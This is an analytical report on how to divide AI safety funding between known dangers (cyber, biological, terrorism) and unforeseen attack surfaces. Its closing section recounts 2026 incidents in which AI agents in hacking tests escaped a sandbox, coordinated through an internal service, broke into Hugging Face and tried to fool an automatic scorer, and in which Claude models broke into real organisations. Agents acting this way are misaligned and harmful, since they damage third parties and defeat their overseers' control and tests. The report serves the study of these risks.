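AISI builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to see how far a model can carry an attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines across four subnetworks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the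 ability to stick to a long plan.

Some closed models have completed simulated end-to-end cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulations. But the simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A completed run therefore shows that a model can chain together dozens of steps against an undefended network. This is probably a greater concern for organisations with weak defences, such as a small town council, than for a large bank.

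The evidence on biology is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person trial mentioned earlier, the largest public experiment of its kind. The researchers recruited people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous help.

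Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model how someone makes a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. They had safety training, but nobody taught them the methods, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

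AI may still have made a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting people's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

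Using a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval is consistent with no benefit.

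The trial makes it unlikely that the models of that time had a very large effect on beginners. But participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks, and models have improved since. The researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

Beginners may also be the wrong people to test. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, who would already have the practical skill that the trial's participants lacked. In company tests described in the article, models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices. A null result for novices therefore gives only limited reassurance about experts.

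Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND paper, argues that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. From this case and from past efforts to document how to make viruses, they identify elements of success that a model can put into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

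Results on written tests fit their view. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting designed to probe practical knowledge. A model can draw on many scattered facts without years of experience. Jasper Götting, who helped create the test, told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit only because they need those years to hold so many facts in mind.

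The laboratory trial is some evidence against this. Nearly all of its participants failed, even though they had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey used. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn some of the work by watching it. But the models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents, and mistakes like these could be written down and corrected. If they caused many of the failures, better models could lower the barrier. An attacker could also take far longer than the trial's eight weeks. So tacit knowledge probably did protect against beginners in 2025, but relying on it for long would be unwise.

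### Severe harm and little time

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost every AI leader Axios asks in private about their worst fear names a pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly for anyone to stop. The article calls this plausible but not likely. Those who put known dangers first reply that a small chance of millions of deaths justifies a large effort, and that the lags described above give an estimate of when it could happen. A harm nobody has imagined might be as bad, but nothing suggests it will happen next year.

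A larger group of experts also ranked the familiar dangers near the top. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers, here over three rounds. From a list of 24 risks, each expert judged those within their own expertise and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows four of the five risks the experts considered most severe.

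| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The percentages are very high, but they include events that wouldn't kill a million people, such as a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. In tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, forecasters have given estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The top two categories also overlap, and "dangerous capabilities" includes deception and persuasion as well as weapons and hacking.

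The survey is less useful for choosing between known and unknown dangers. The experts rated risks from a list that other researchers had compiled from 74 earlier frameworks, so they could not compare those risks with any missing from the list. They also gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions, and might well have done the same for a risk nobody had identified.

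Casper and his colleagues at Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center used a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how. Their imagined disaster is an AI-assisted terrorist attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the broad fields are not hard to predict: biology, chemistry and cyber. He expects the attackers to use an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. He sees credible risks within a year or two, if not already, but is less certain about biology and chemistry, where there is less open research and has been no major incident so far.

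Casper's view carries weight because he studies how safeguards fail. But part of his reason for naming those three fields is that AI companies and government institutes already focus on them, and critics of the lists complain about exactly that. (He is also one of the survey's many contributing authors, so the two sources are not wholly independent.)

Biosecurity practitioners have a different objection. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. Part of the answer is that pathogens make poor weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim a contagious virus, and vaccinating their own side first would reveal the plan. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes some steps towards a biological weapon easier, but it makes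 those other attacks easier too, so Olvera thinks it does not yet change an attacker's calculation much. This reasoning applies less well to someone who simply wants to kill as many people as possible.

In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says he thinks terrorists are most likely to use AI for attacks with guns and explosives, because they already kill thousands of people a year that way. ISIS has circulated a guide to AI tools and trains supporters to use them. Police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Brobst wants AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and to hire specialists in conventional attacks.

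He compares two pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombers killed 5 people, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino attackers killed 14, while those in Paris killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, which seems reasonable, though four attacks cannot establish it. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that the effect of AI on extremists will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

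Whether Brobst's priority is right depends on a probability that nobody knows. If AI turned ten attacks like San Bernardino into ten like Paris, about 1,160 more people would die. That is close to the 1,000 deaths expected from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that killed a million. The pandemic matters far more than the attacks if its true chance is one in a hundred, and far less if it is one in a hundred thousand.

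Brobst's argument also counts against the pre-mortem. An attack like Oklahoma City passes Casper's threshold of 50 deaths, so a bomb built with a chatbot's advice could be the first major AI-assisted attack. It would fall outside Casper's three fields, but explosives are already a known danger. Like Hersman and Nelson, Brobst gives a reason to lengthen the list of known dangers, but leaves open how much to spend on looking for dangers that nobody has named.

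### What measurement can buy

Funders of work on a known capability have some way to find out what their money achieved. AISI has tracked models' hacking skill since 2023, when the best models could complete apprentice-level tasks. By 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models had begun to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. Other people can attack a new safeguard and count how often they get through. The laboratory trial was underpowered, but its researchers could say by how much, so the next team knows roughly how to design a better one.

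Casper thinks this kind of work has already produced strong protection for closed models. Developers can filter hazardous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse disguised requests, monitor conversations and restrict suspicious users. State-of-the-art refusal training uses more than a million hours of processor time to find weaknesses and train against them. Casper says no known attack defeats all these measures combined, though he does not call them perfect.

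The survey also offers some support, though it is weak evidence that the risk from known capabilities is unusually easy to reduce. The experts thought pragmatic precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by somewhat under half. But they expected an even larger proportional fall in the risk from competition between developers, which no capability test measures. Saeri and colleagues also caution that a risk that starts high has more room to fall.

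A good measurement can still come too late or lead to the wrong spending. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, the companies had replaced the models the researchers tested. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their answers may not show what they would do otherwise. The best-tested safeguards protect closed models, but Casper expects most serious incidents to come from open or badly protected ones. The Decoder reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop British and American government testers from getting help with offensive cyber operations.

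Even if a known danger should come first, AI research may not be the best way to reduce it. David Manheim, whose essay on attack surfaces was discussed earlier, told Transformer that most of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, agreed that money would do the most good closing basic gaps in biological defence. In early 2026, for instance, American law did not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check whether an order could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. A funder could accept that an engineered pandemic is the greatest danger and still conclude that another test of a chatbot is a poor use of money.

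### Starting from a danger that someone can describe

Suppose a funder gives a team a million euros to work directly on unknown dangers. With no threat model or test to start from, the team will struggle to decide whom to hire. It will probably begin with known dangers and vary the attacker, the method or the target. Defenders of known priorities argue that the funder might as well have paid for work on those dangers from the start. Researchers usually do better work when they have a definite problem, and what they build may also help with problems they did not foresee.

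This argument is strongest if unknown dangers tend to resemble known ones. One example is deceptive alignment, in which a model looks well behaved because it is gaming its training to pursue some other goal. Nobody knows quite how this would develop or what it would look like inside the model, and any detailed guess is likely to be wrong. But if such a model caused a disaster, investigators could probably recognise afterwards that deception had been part of the problem. Methods for detecting deception might therefore help against versions of it that no one had described.

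Writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent their careers on environmental risks and claim no special expertise in AI, argue more generally that, in their experience, new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. They note that the AI agents in the Hugging Face attack often used methods that human hackers have used for decades. Anyone who had secured a network against those hackers would have had a head start.

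Whether two dangers resemble each other depends largely on how closely one looks. After a disaster, people can nearly always find something familiar in it, even if the likeness would not have helped them prepare. "Deception" is also broad enough to cover failures that need quite different remedies. A detector for hidden plans would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, which harmed some users without any hidden plan that investigators have reported. A human attacker can also switch to a target that defenders have not prepared, where knowing the method may not help much.

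A shared software tool designed for only one use usually works badly for the next, so it makes sense to design for several uses that differ as much as possible. Similarly, researchers who hope their work will carry over to unknown dangers should test it on several very different known ones. This is still work on known dangers, but it requires a wider selection than three or four tracked categories.

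### Claims that nobody can check

The last argument concerns accountability. If someone claims that unknown dangers deserve half of a budget, nobody can show that the right share is a tenth. The same appeal to the unknown could justify stopping AI development, because it might lead to something terrible, or speeding it up, because advanced AI might protect people from something worse. It could also justify almost any research project, since any might turn out to matter. The writers in Breakthrough Journal think that anyone who warns of a catastrophe should have to explain how it would actually happen, which nobody can do for an unknown danger.

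People can check some claims about unknown dangers as a class, though not about any one of them. They can take a list of risks from 2023, record the serious harms that AI caused over the next three years, and count how many were missing from the list. A team that searches for new dangers can announce in advance where it will look and for how long, publish what it finds, and accept a smaller budget if it keeps finding nothing. These checks would make it much harder to abuse unknown dangers as an argument for funding, though they would not show what share of a budget the search should get.

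The gravest known dangers are also hard to check. Batalis estimates that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. Two experts whom Olvera consulted estimated how many people in American universities could misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND arrived at 6,000 to 10,000. Michael Montague, who made stricter assumptions about who could activate an assembled genome and work undetected for long enough, arrived at 40 to 70. Their estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred, even though specialists have studied this danger for decades. A funder who required a reliable estimate before paying for any work would have to reject much of the work on biological weapons too.

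## The case for putting unanticipated attack surfaces first

Specialists agree on what a virus attacks, even if they disagree a hundredfold about how many people could misuse its genome. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (Manheim, 2024) starts from this agreement. A pathogen has to harm a host's body, and human bodies are close to a fixed target. They change very slowly and have evolved defences against infection, and researchers study them intensively.

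An AI system could harm people's bodies, as a pathogen can, but it could also act through computers, infrastructure, markets, courts, governments and social life. Manheim calls this attack surface "near unlimited". He adds that many of these systems are poorly understood and were not built to withstand attack. If he is right, a list of three or four fields is much less likely to cover the ways an AI could attack than a list of pathogens is to cover the main biological threats.

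Some readers of the essay disagreed, and one pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim replied that these are still living hosts, with the same sort of stable and well-adapted defences as people. His reply is fair about the kind of target but does less to address the number of targets, since a country with excellent hospitals may do little to monitor its wheat for disease.

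Another reader doubted that anyone understands immunology well. The reader expected an immunologist to laugh if asked whether a new vaccine ingredient would turn the immune system against the body's own tissue, and to recommend laboratory tests followed by trials. Manheim conceded that immunology lacks the exact models physics has. But immunologists do have accepted, if expensive, ways to find out, and predictive models that can be right about 70% of the time on some narrow questions. With AI, he said, nobody can verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment reveals little about how people might misuse it later. This is a better argument than the one about how much people already know, because nobody can run a trial attack on a whole economy the way a vaccine developer can run a trial on volunteers.

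A third objection was that a comparison is only good or bad for some purpose. The commenter observed that he and Manheim were extremely similar in anatomy but probably quite different in their taste in films. Manheim answered that he had seen people use the general comparison carelessly. He accepted narrower comparisons, such as that AI can proliferate as nuclear weapons can, but strongly opposed the claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

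Manheim's contrast only partly helps a funder decide how to divide money. It gives a reason to think AI's attack surface is hard to list, but does not show how likely an attack on the unlisted parts is or how much harm it would do.

Manheim's essay also suggests that defences against AI are neglected. Biological weapons are banned internationally, health agencies know where to report an outbreak, and laboratories have safety standards. He estimated in 2024 that at most a few thousand people were working on managing AI risk, with a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and nobody had yet settled what companies should report after an incident. Money often achieves more in a field that has little of it. But biology still has gaps that are cheap to close, such as unscreened DNA orders, so a funder can't assume that the next million euros would achieve less there.

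### What testers do not think to test

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reach a similar conclusion. They point out that evaluators have to choose which capabilities to investigate. If evaluators overlook a way a model could cause harm, they won't design a test for it, and good results on other tests are no evidence that the model can't cause harm that way. A test can still reveal something its designers weren't looking for, as when OpenAI's hacking evaluation ended in a real break-in at Hugging Face, but evaluators can't rely on that.

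Barnett and Thiergart then argue that evaluators cannot fill the gaps by asking what a skilled person could do. Human skills tend to come in a familiar order, so a teacher can assume that a student who fails at algebra will not manage calculus. AI models do not learn as people do, so nobody can guarantee that an easier "precursor" skill will appear before a dangerous one. If some third factor produces both, they might appear in the same new model, and evaluators who were waiting for the easier skill would get no warning.

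There is less evidence for this step. The genomic model mentioned earlier is only a possibility, and GPT-4 Turbo's sudden improvement was in a skill that evaluators were already measuring. An odd mixture of skills can surprise people, but the surprise may be that a model is much better than expected at attacking a target people already guard.

Finally, they argue that the problem grows as models improve. Stronger models may gain abilities that evaluators had dismissed as implausible. Some may learn new skills by themselves after testing, so evaluators would have no fixed set of skills to test. If AI systems take over AI research, people may no longer understand the newest systems well enough to know what to look for. These are good reasons to expect more surprises, but defenders can also use stronger models to think of threats. Whether the problem grows therefore depends partly on whether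 AI helps attackers think of new attacks more than it helps defenders anticipate them.

A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), sets out the assumptions behind the claim that a model is safe because it did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. One is that evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm. Developers seldom state this assumption, but the claim fails without it, however carefully they run the tests.

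When evaluators use a task as a stand-in for a real attack, they also assume that the attack requires the same skill. Otherwise, a model's failure at the task doesn't show that it can't carry out the attack. For example, a model that fails a test of breaking a bank's encryption might still get into the bank's systems by persuading an employee to read out a password. The evaluators would have anticipated the target and the theft but missed one way of committing it.

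Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption of complete threat modelling might be defensible for misuse by people. Evaluators would need to be justifiably confident that they could find every route malicious people could find, which is hard if the attackers work for a well-funded state. It is harder still when the threat is an AI system acting on its own, because the system may notice routes that no human would. They consider the assumption impossible to justify at present for future autonomous systems.

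They want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the defence. If the experts find it inadequate for a high-risk system, development should stop. They say nobody can currently give an adequate defence for future autonomous systems, so a strict version of this rule would stop some development immediately.

That is quite different from paying people to search for new threats. In their paper on evaluations, Barnett and Thiergart recommend audits by outsiders with full access, cautious limits on development, stronger security at AI companies, monitoring for misbehaviour, and more research into risks and safeguards. Audits and research could include a search for unlisted threats, but the paper's main conclusion is that governments and companies should rely less on tests.

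This reasoning counts against searching for unknown attack surfaces in some cases. If an autonomous AI can find attack routes that people cannot imagine, a team of people hired to imagine them will miss them too. A search is more likely to work against human attackers, because the searchers only have to think of what other people might think of. The argument therefore supports funding searches for new kinds of misuse, but favors other protections against autonomous systems.

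### Judging the attacker's general power

An older version of the argument came out of a dispute over funding. In December 2010, MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* invited donations, which Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a start-up, would match up to $125,000. In an online discussion of the appeal, a sceptic argued that other risks might deserve the money more. He had considered several ways an AI might overpower humanity, including cyberwar and advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and found none convincing.

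A defender of the institute replied that this was the wrong way to assess a risk. He compared it to securing a computer by fixing flaws one at a time as people report them, without installing a firewall. For each technique discussed, he argued, there might be countless others that nobody had thought of. He imagined a world in which Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, had died in a road accident before thinking of it. Analysts there might study cyberwar, decide that AI was no great threat, and never know that they had left out nanotechnology.

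He proposed looking at the power of intelligence in general. A chimpanzee could list every way it knew that humans might defeat chimpanzees, find a counter to each, and still be completely wrong about the danger. On this view, people should ask how much more capable than humans an AI might become, and put little weight on whether they can name the methods it would use.

The sceptic objected that such reasoning could undermine any evidence against a danger, since people could equally say that hidden aliens might attack by unknown means. The defender answered that anyone worried about aliens must first explain why they might arrive soon, whereas progress in computing and neuroscience gave some reason to expect powerful AI. His argument is also open to evidence, which appeals to the unknown often aren't. He accepted that if nobody could find a single example in which greater intelligence gave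 an attacker an advantage, that would weaken the claim that it gives one in general.

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, a more recent essay on the falling cost of dangerous capabilities, similarly describes superintelligent AI (AI far better than people in every field) as a route to all other strategically important capabilities. If so, a list of separate capabilities would be a poor guide to what such a system could do.

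But the comparison with chimpanzees leaves out much of what makes intelligence powerful. Humans came to dominate other animals by accumulating tools and knowledge over many generations and working together in large numbers. The defender himself noted that an army from 2000 would defeat one from 1800 because of its accumulated technology, without being any more intelligent. The later army would also have factories and fuel, which a newly trained AI would have to obtain.

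This argument supports a search for weak points even less than Barnett and Thiergart's does. The defender told his opponent not to imagine the methods an AI might use. Someone who took that advice would watch general capability, perhaps with thresholds like those OpenAI proposed in November 2026, and would try to make powerful systems safe in general. They would have little reason to hire an expert on food distribution to look for weak points.

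### Attackers who change their methods

A more practical reason to look beyond the list of known dangers is that attackers can switch methods when defenders make one harder. An attacker who wants money, publicity or deaths may not care much how they get them. Work on known dangers can therefore push attacks towards whatever the defenders left out, and more effective work diverts more of them.

In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders explains that he and Todd Sandler expected terrorist groups to economise on scarce resources, much as businesses do when they replace a material that is too expensive. William Landes had found in 1978 that hijackings fell sharply after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, but Enders and Sandler wanted to know what the would-be hijackers did next.

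*UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) then examined quarterly figures on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. It used a vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each type of attack from the past numbers of every type, and so can show whether one type tends to rise as another falls. It also used an intervention analysis, which estimates how the numbers changed after a policy began.

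| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings and diplomatic incidents | Kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers hold hostages in a building |
| Fortified embassies | Barricade missions | Assassinations, in the long run |
| The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy | No noticeable long-term effect | No noticeable long-term effect |

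The shift can make the remaining attacks worse. In an article from the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists switched from attacking facilities to people, there may have been fewer incidents but more human suffering. A defender who counted only incidents would have considered the policy a success.

Enders and Sandler also found the opposite effect, which matters just as much to a funder. Some types of attack were complements, meaning they rose and fell together. Metal detectors reduced diplomatic incidents as well as hijackings, although airports did not install them to protect embassies. Defending a listed target can therefore protect some others.

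The evidence for the whole pattern is limited. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but only that they may displace attacks to other types. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime-prevention measures, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, but that rating covers only hijackings.

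The findings carry over to AI only in part. Kidnapping and assassination were old methods police already knew, and Enders expects terrorists to move to other "similar types of attacks". The figures he and Sandler used sorted attacks by type, so their method was well suited to detecting a move between familiar types but poorly suited to detecting a type nobody had named. Their work is good evidence that attackers adapt, but not that they usually do so by inventing something new.

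AI might change this by making unfamiliar methods easier to learn. Kidnapping requires different skills and contacts from hijacking, and acquiring them takes time. Someone with a capable model could get competent advice on a new method in an afternoon. The model's safeguards might even lead them to an unlisted method, if its classifiers block questions about pathogens and explosives but not questions about wrecking a grain market.

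Governments enforce the ban on chemical weapons largely by controlling and monitoring their ingredients. *AI and Cheap Weapons* warns that an AI with a strong grasp of chemistry might find ways to make a banned substance from ingredients that nobody controls, or design a new weapon whose ingredients regulators have never had reason to watch. An attacker would know what to avoid from the list of controlled ingredients. The danger would still be within a known domain, though, and chemists who worked on it full time would be the people most likely to notice the gap in the controls.

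Substitution also requires an attacker with a goal. An autonomous AI might look for a way round an obstacle, much as a terrorist group does. But GPT-4o's flattery was not a response to defences elsewhere. Better defences in one place give no reason to expect more accidents or harmful side effects in another.

Even with a determined attacker, displacement can be partial. A defence that prevents forty attacks but causes ten equally harmful ones of another kind is still worth having. A funder who learns that attackers will adapt should spend something on tracking what they switch to, but needs to know how many switch and how much damage they do before moving most of the budget.

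### How much of the danger lies outside the list

The near-unlimited attack surface Manheim describes doesn't imply that most of the danger is in the unlisted part, partly because the number of routes depends on how finely an analyst divides them. An analyst could count an attack on hospitals as one route, or count every flaw in every machine in every hospital and get millions of routes, though the danger would be the same.

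Analysts can't simply add up the probabilities of possible harms. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main limitation of current risk analysis is that analysts can't complete the "catastrophic event space", the set of large-scale harms to which they might assign probabilities. They add that people tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. These limits are equally good reasons to distrust low and high estimates of unlisted dangers.

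A little probability theory shows what is missing. Let C be a catastrophe, and call a list complete if it contains every route that matters. Then:

P(C) = P(C if complete) × P(complete) + P(C if incomplete) × P(incomplete)

Suppose a developer's tests imply a 1% chance of catastrophe if its list is complete, and Barnett and Thiergart establish a 90% chance that it is incomplete. If the chance of catastrophe with an incomplete list is 1.1%, the overall chance is 1.09%, close to the developer's estimate. If it is 10%, the overall chance is 9.1%, far above that estimate. Barnett and Thiergart have good arguments about whether the list is complete, but they offer much less on how much danger the omissions add, which affects the overall chance far more.

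The formula refutes the claim that a model must be safe because it passed every test. Even if the tests bring the risk from listed dangers down to zero, the risk from unlisted ones remains. If developers reduce only the listed dangers, the unlisted ones will make up a growing share of the remaining risk. So a funder might reasonably put known dangers first today and unknown ones first later.

The omitted dangers may be milder on average, because people who draw up lists try to begin with the worst things they can think of. A human attacker also has to think of an unlisted route before using it, and most criminals will miss one that specialists have missed for years. But companies do not choose which dangers to list by severity alone, and may leave out a grave one because nobody can yet measure it.

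Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, objected to filling this gap with imagination. He complained that "possibilistic" thinking, or thinking about what could conceivably go wrong, was replacing thinking about probabilities. Once people treat ignorance as a reason to act, they may take hasty and dangerous measures against threats that were never likely. His warning applies to anyone who argues that funders must pay because an attack route exists and the worst outcome would be terrible. It applies equally to people who defend spending on research on biological weapons risks by describing the most lethal pathogen they can imagine.

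### Bottlenecks that many routes share

Defenders of known priorities also reply that attacks that look very different may share the same bottlenecks. An attack on a power grid and an attack with a virus may both require money, skilled helpers, access to a target and enough time to work without being caught. If most routes to a catastrophe pass through a few such bottlenecks, guarding them protects against many routes that nobody has listed.

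Suppose each route of attack has its own cost, equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100,000, and the attacker picks the cheapest. The cheapest of 4 routes costs $20,000 on average, while the cheapest of 99 costs $1,000. A larger attack surface therefore helps the attacker a great deal, even though they use only one route.

Every route may also share a cost, such as recruiting a team and hiding it from the police. If that cost is $10,000, the extra routes lower the attacker's average total from $30,000 to $11,000, a fall of nearly two thirds. If it is $500,000, the total falls only from $520,000 to $501,000. The size of the attack surface therefore matters most when the shared cost is low.

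AI may reduce some of these shared obstacles. *AI and Cheap Weapons* distinguishes weapons that are hard to make mainly because they require expertise from those, such as nuclear weapons, that are hard because of the physical work. The essay predicts that expert advice will help far more with biological weapons, since a laboratory costs much less than a nuclear programme.

The essay's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had plenty of money and willing helpers, and was determined to cause mass deaths. It still failed with botulinum toxin and with anthrax, where it had grown a harmless vaccine strain, and its sarin was too impure to kill on the scale it wanted. The essay attributes these failures to a poor understanding of the weapons, and concludes that technical help would have made the weapons far deadlier.

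That conclusion is plausible for the anthrax, since a knowledgeable adviser might have told the cult that its strain was useless, but it is less certain for the attacks as a whole. Nearly all the beginners in the laboratory trial failed even with AI's advice. Mirror life (bacteria built from mirror-image molecules), one of the essay's candidates for a new superweapon, would also first require someone to carry out a long series of difficult experiments.

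Digital attacks face fewer physical obstacles. The essay describes cyberweapons as limited almost entirely by expertise, and many copies of a capable model could supply that expertise and the labour. The same rented computers could be used to attack banks, courts, hospitals and power companies. For these targets, the bottleneck reply is weakest and Manheim's description of a vast and poorly understood attack surface is most worrying.

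A reader's comment on Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking* suggests that, because many disaster scenarios have elements in common, it may be worth guarding against a whole class of events even when no single event in it would justify the expense. Protection against something very unlikely may cost almost nothing extra if people already need the same equipment for something likely. For instance, a hospital that keeps paper copies of its drug charts in case of a power cut is also better prepared for an unforeseen attack on its software.

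Researchers can also use shared bottlenecks to decide where to search first. An unlisted route that one person could follow in a weekend, with a rented model and no special materials, has almost none of the obstacles that police and regulators already watch for, such as the need for a secret factory and forty loyal chemists. Someone investigating whether AI agents could quietly corrupt court records should therefore find out early how many people, how much money and what kind of access it would take. If it would take only one clerk's stolen password, that route deserves attention well before a more spectacular one that needs a laboratory.

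## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 were foreseen

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models attacked real organisations and people during tests of their hacking skill, though nobody had told them to attack those targets. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all tested models for hacking skill for more than a year, so the incidents help check how well a list of known dangers prepares people for what goes wrong.

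Three questions help to judge whether each incident was foreseen: whether the people responsible had listed that area of harm and tested for it, whether their threat model included the target, and whether they expected the right attacker (a human user or the model itself).

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, a model must find a flaw in software and exploit it to retrieve a hidden answer. In July 2026, OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol and others an unreleased research model. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It kept each agent in a sandbox without internet access.

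According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software. They then broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took credentials. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

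Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed what the agents did (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had turned the software service into a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 joined the attack. Agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway to help the group.

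In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mostly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The check they were trying to fool was not in OpenAI's version of the scorer. If Wijk and colleagues are right, locking away the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack.

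OpenAI's 2025 framework, with its cyber category and its worry about models getting past sandboxes, had covered both the place where the defences failed and the model as the culprit. But little in it would have led staff to expect hundreds of agents pooling their work, or another company as the victim. (By 19 July the agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's own research network, which is closer to what the framework described.)

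### Anthropic and AISI examine their own tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incident dated from April. The tests took place in systems run by Irregular, an outside testing partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

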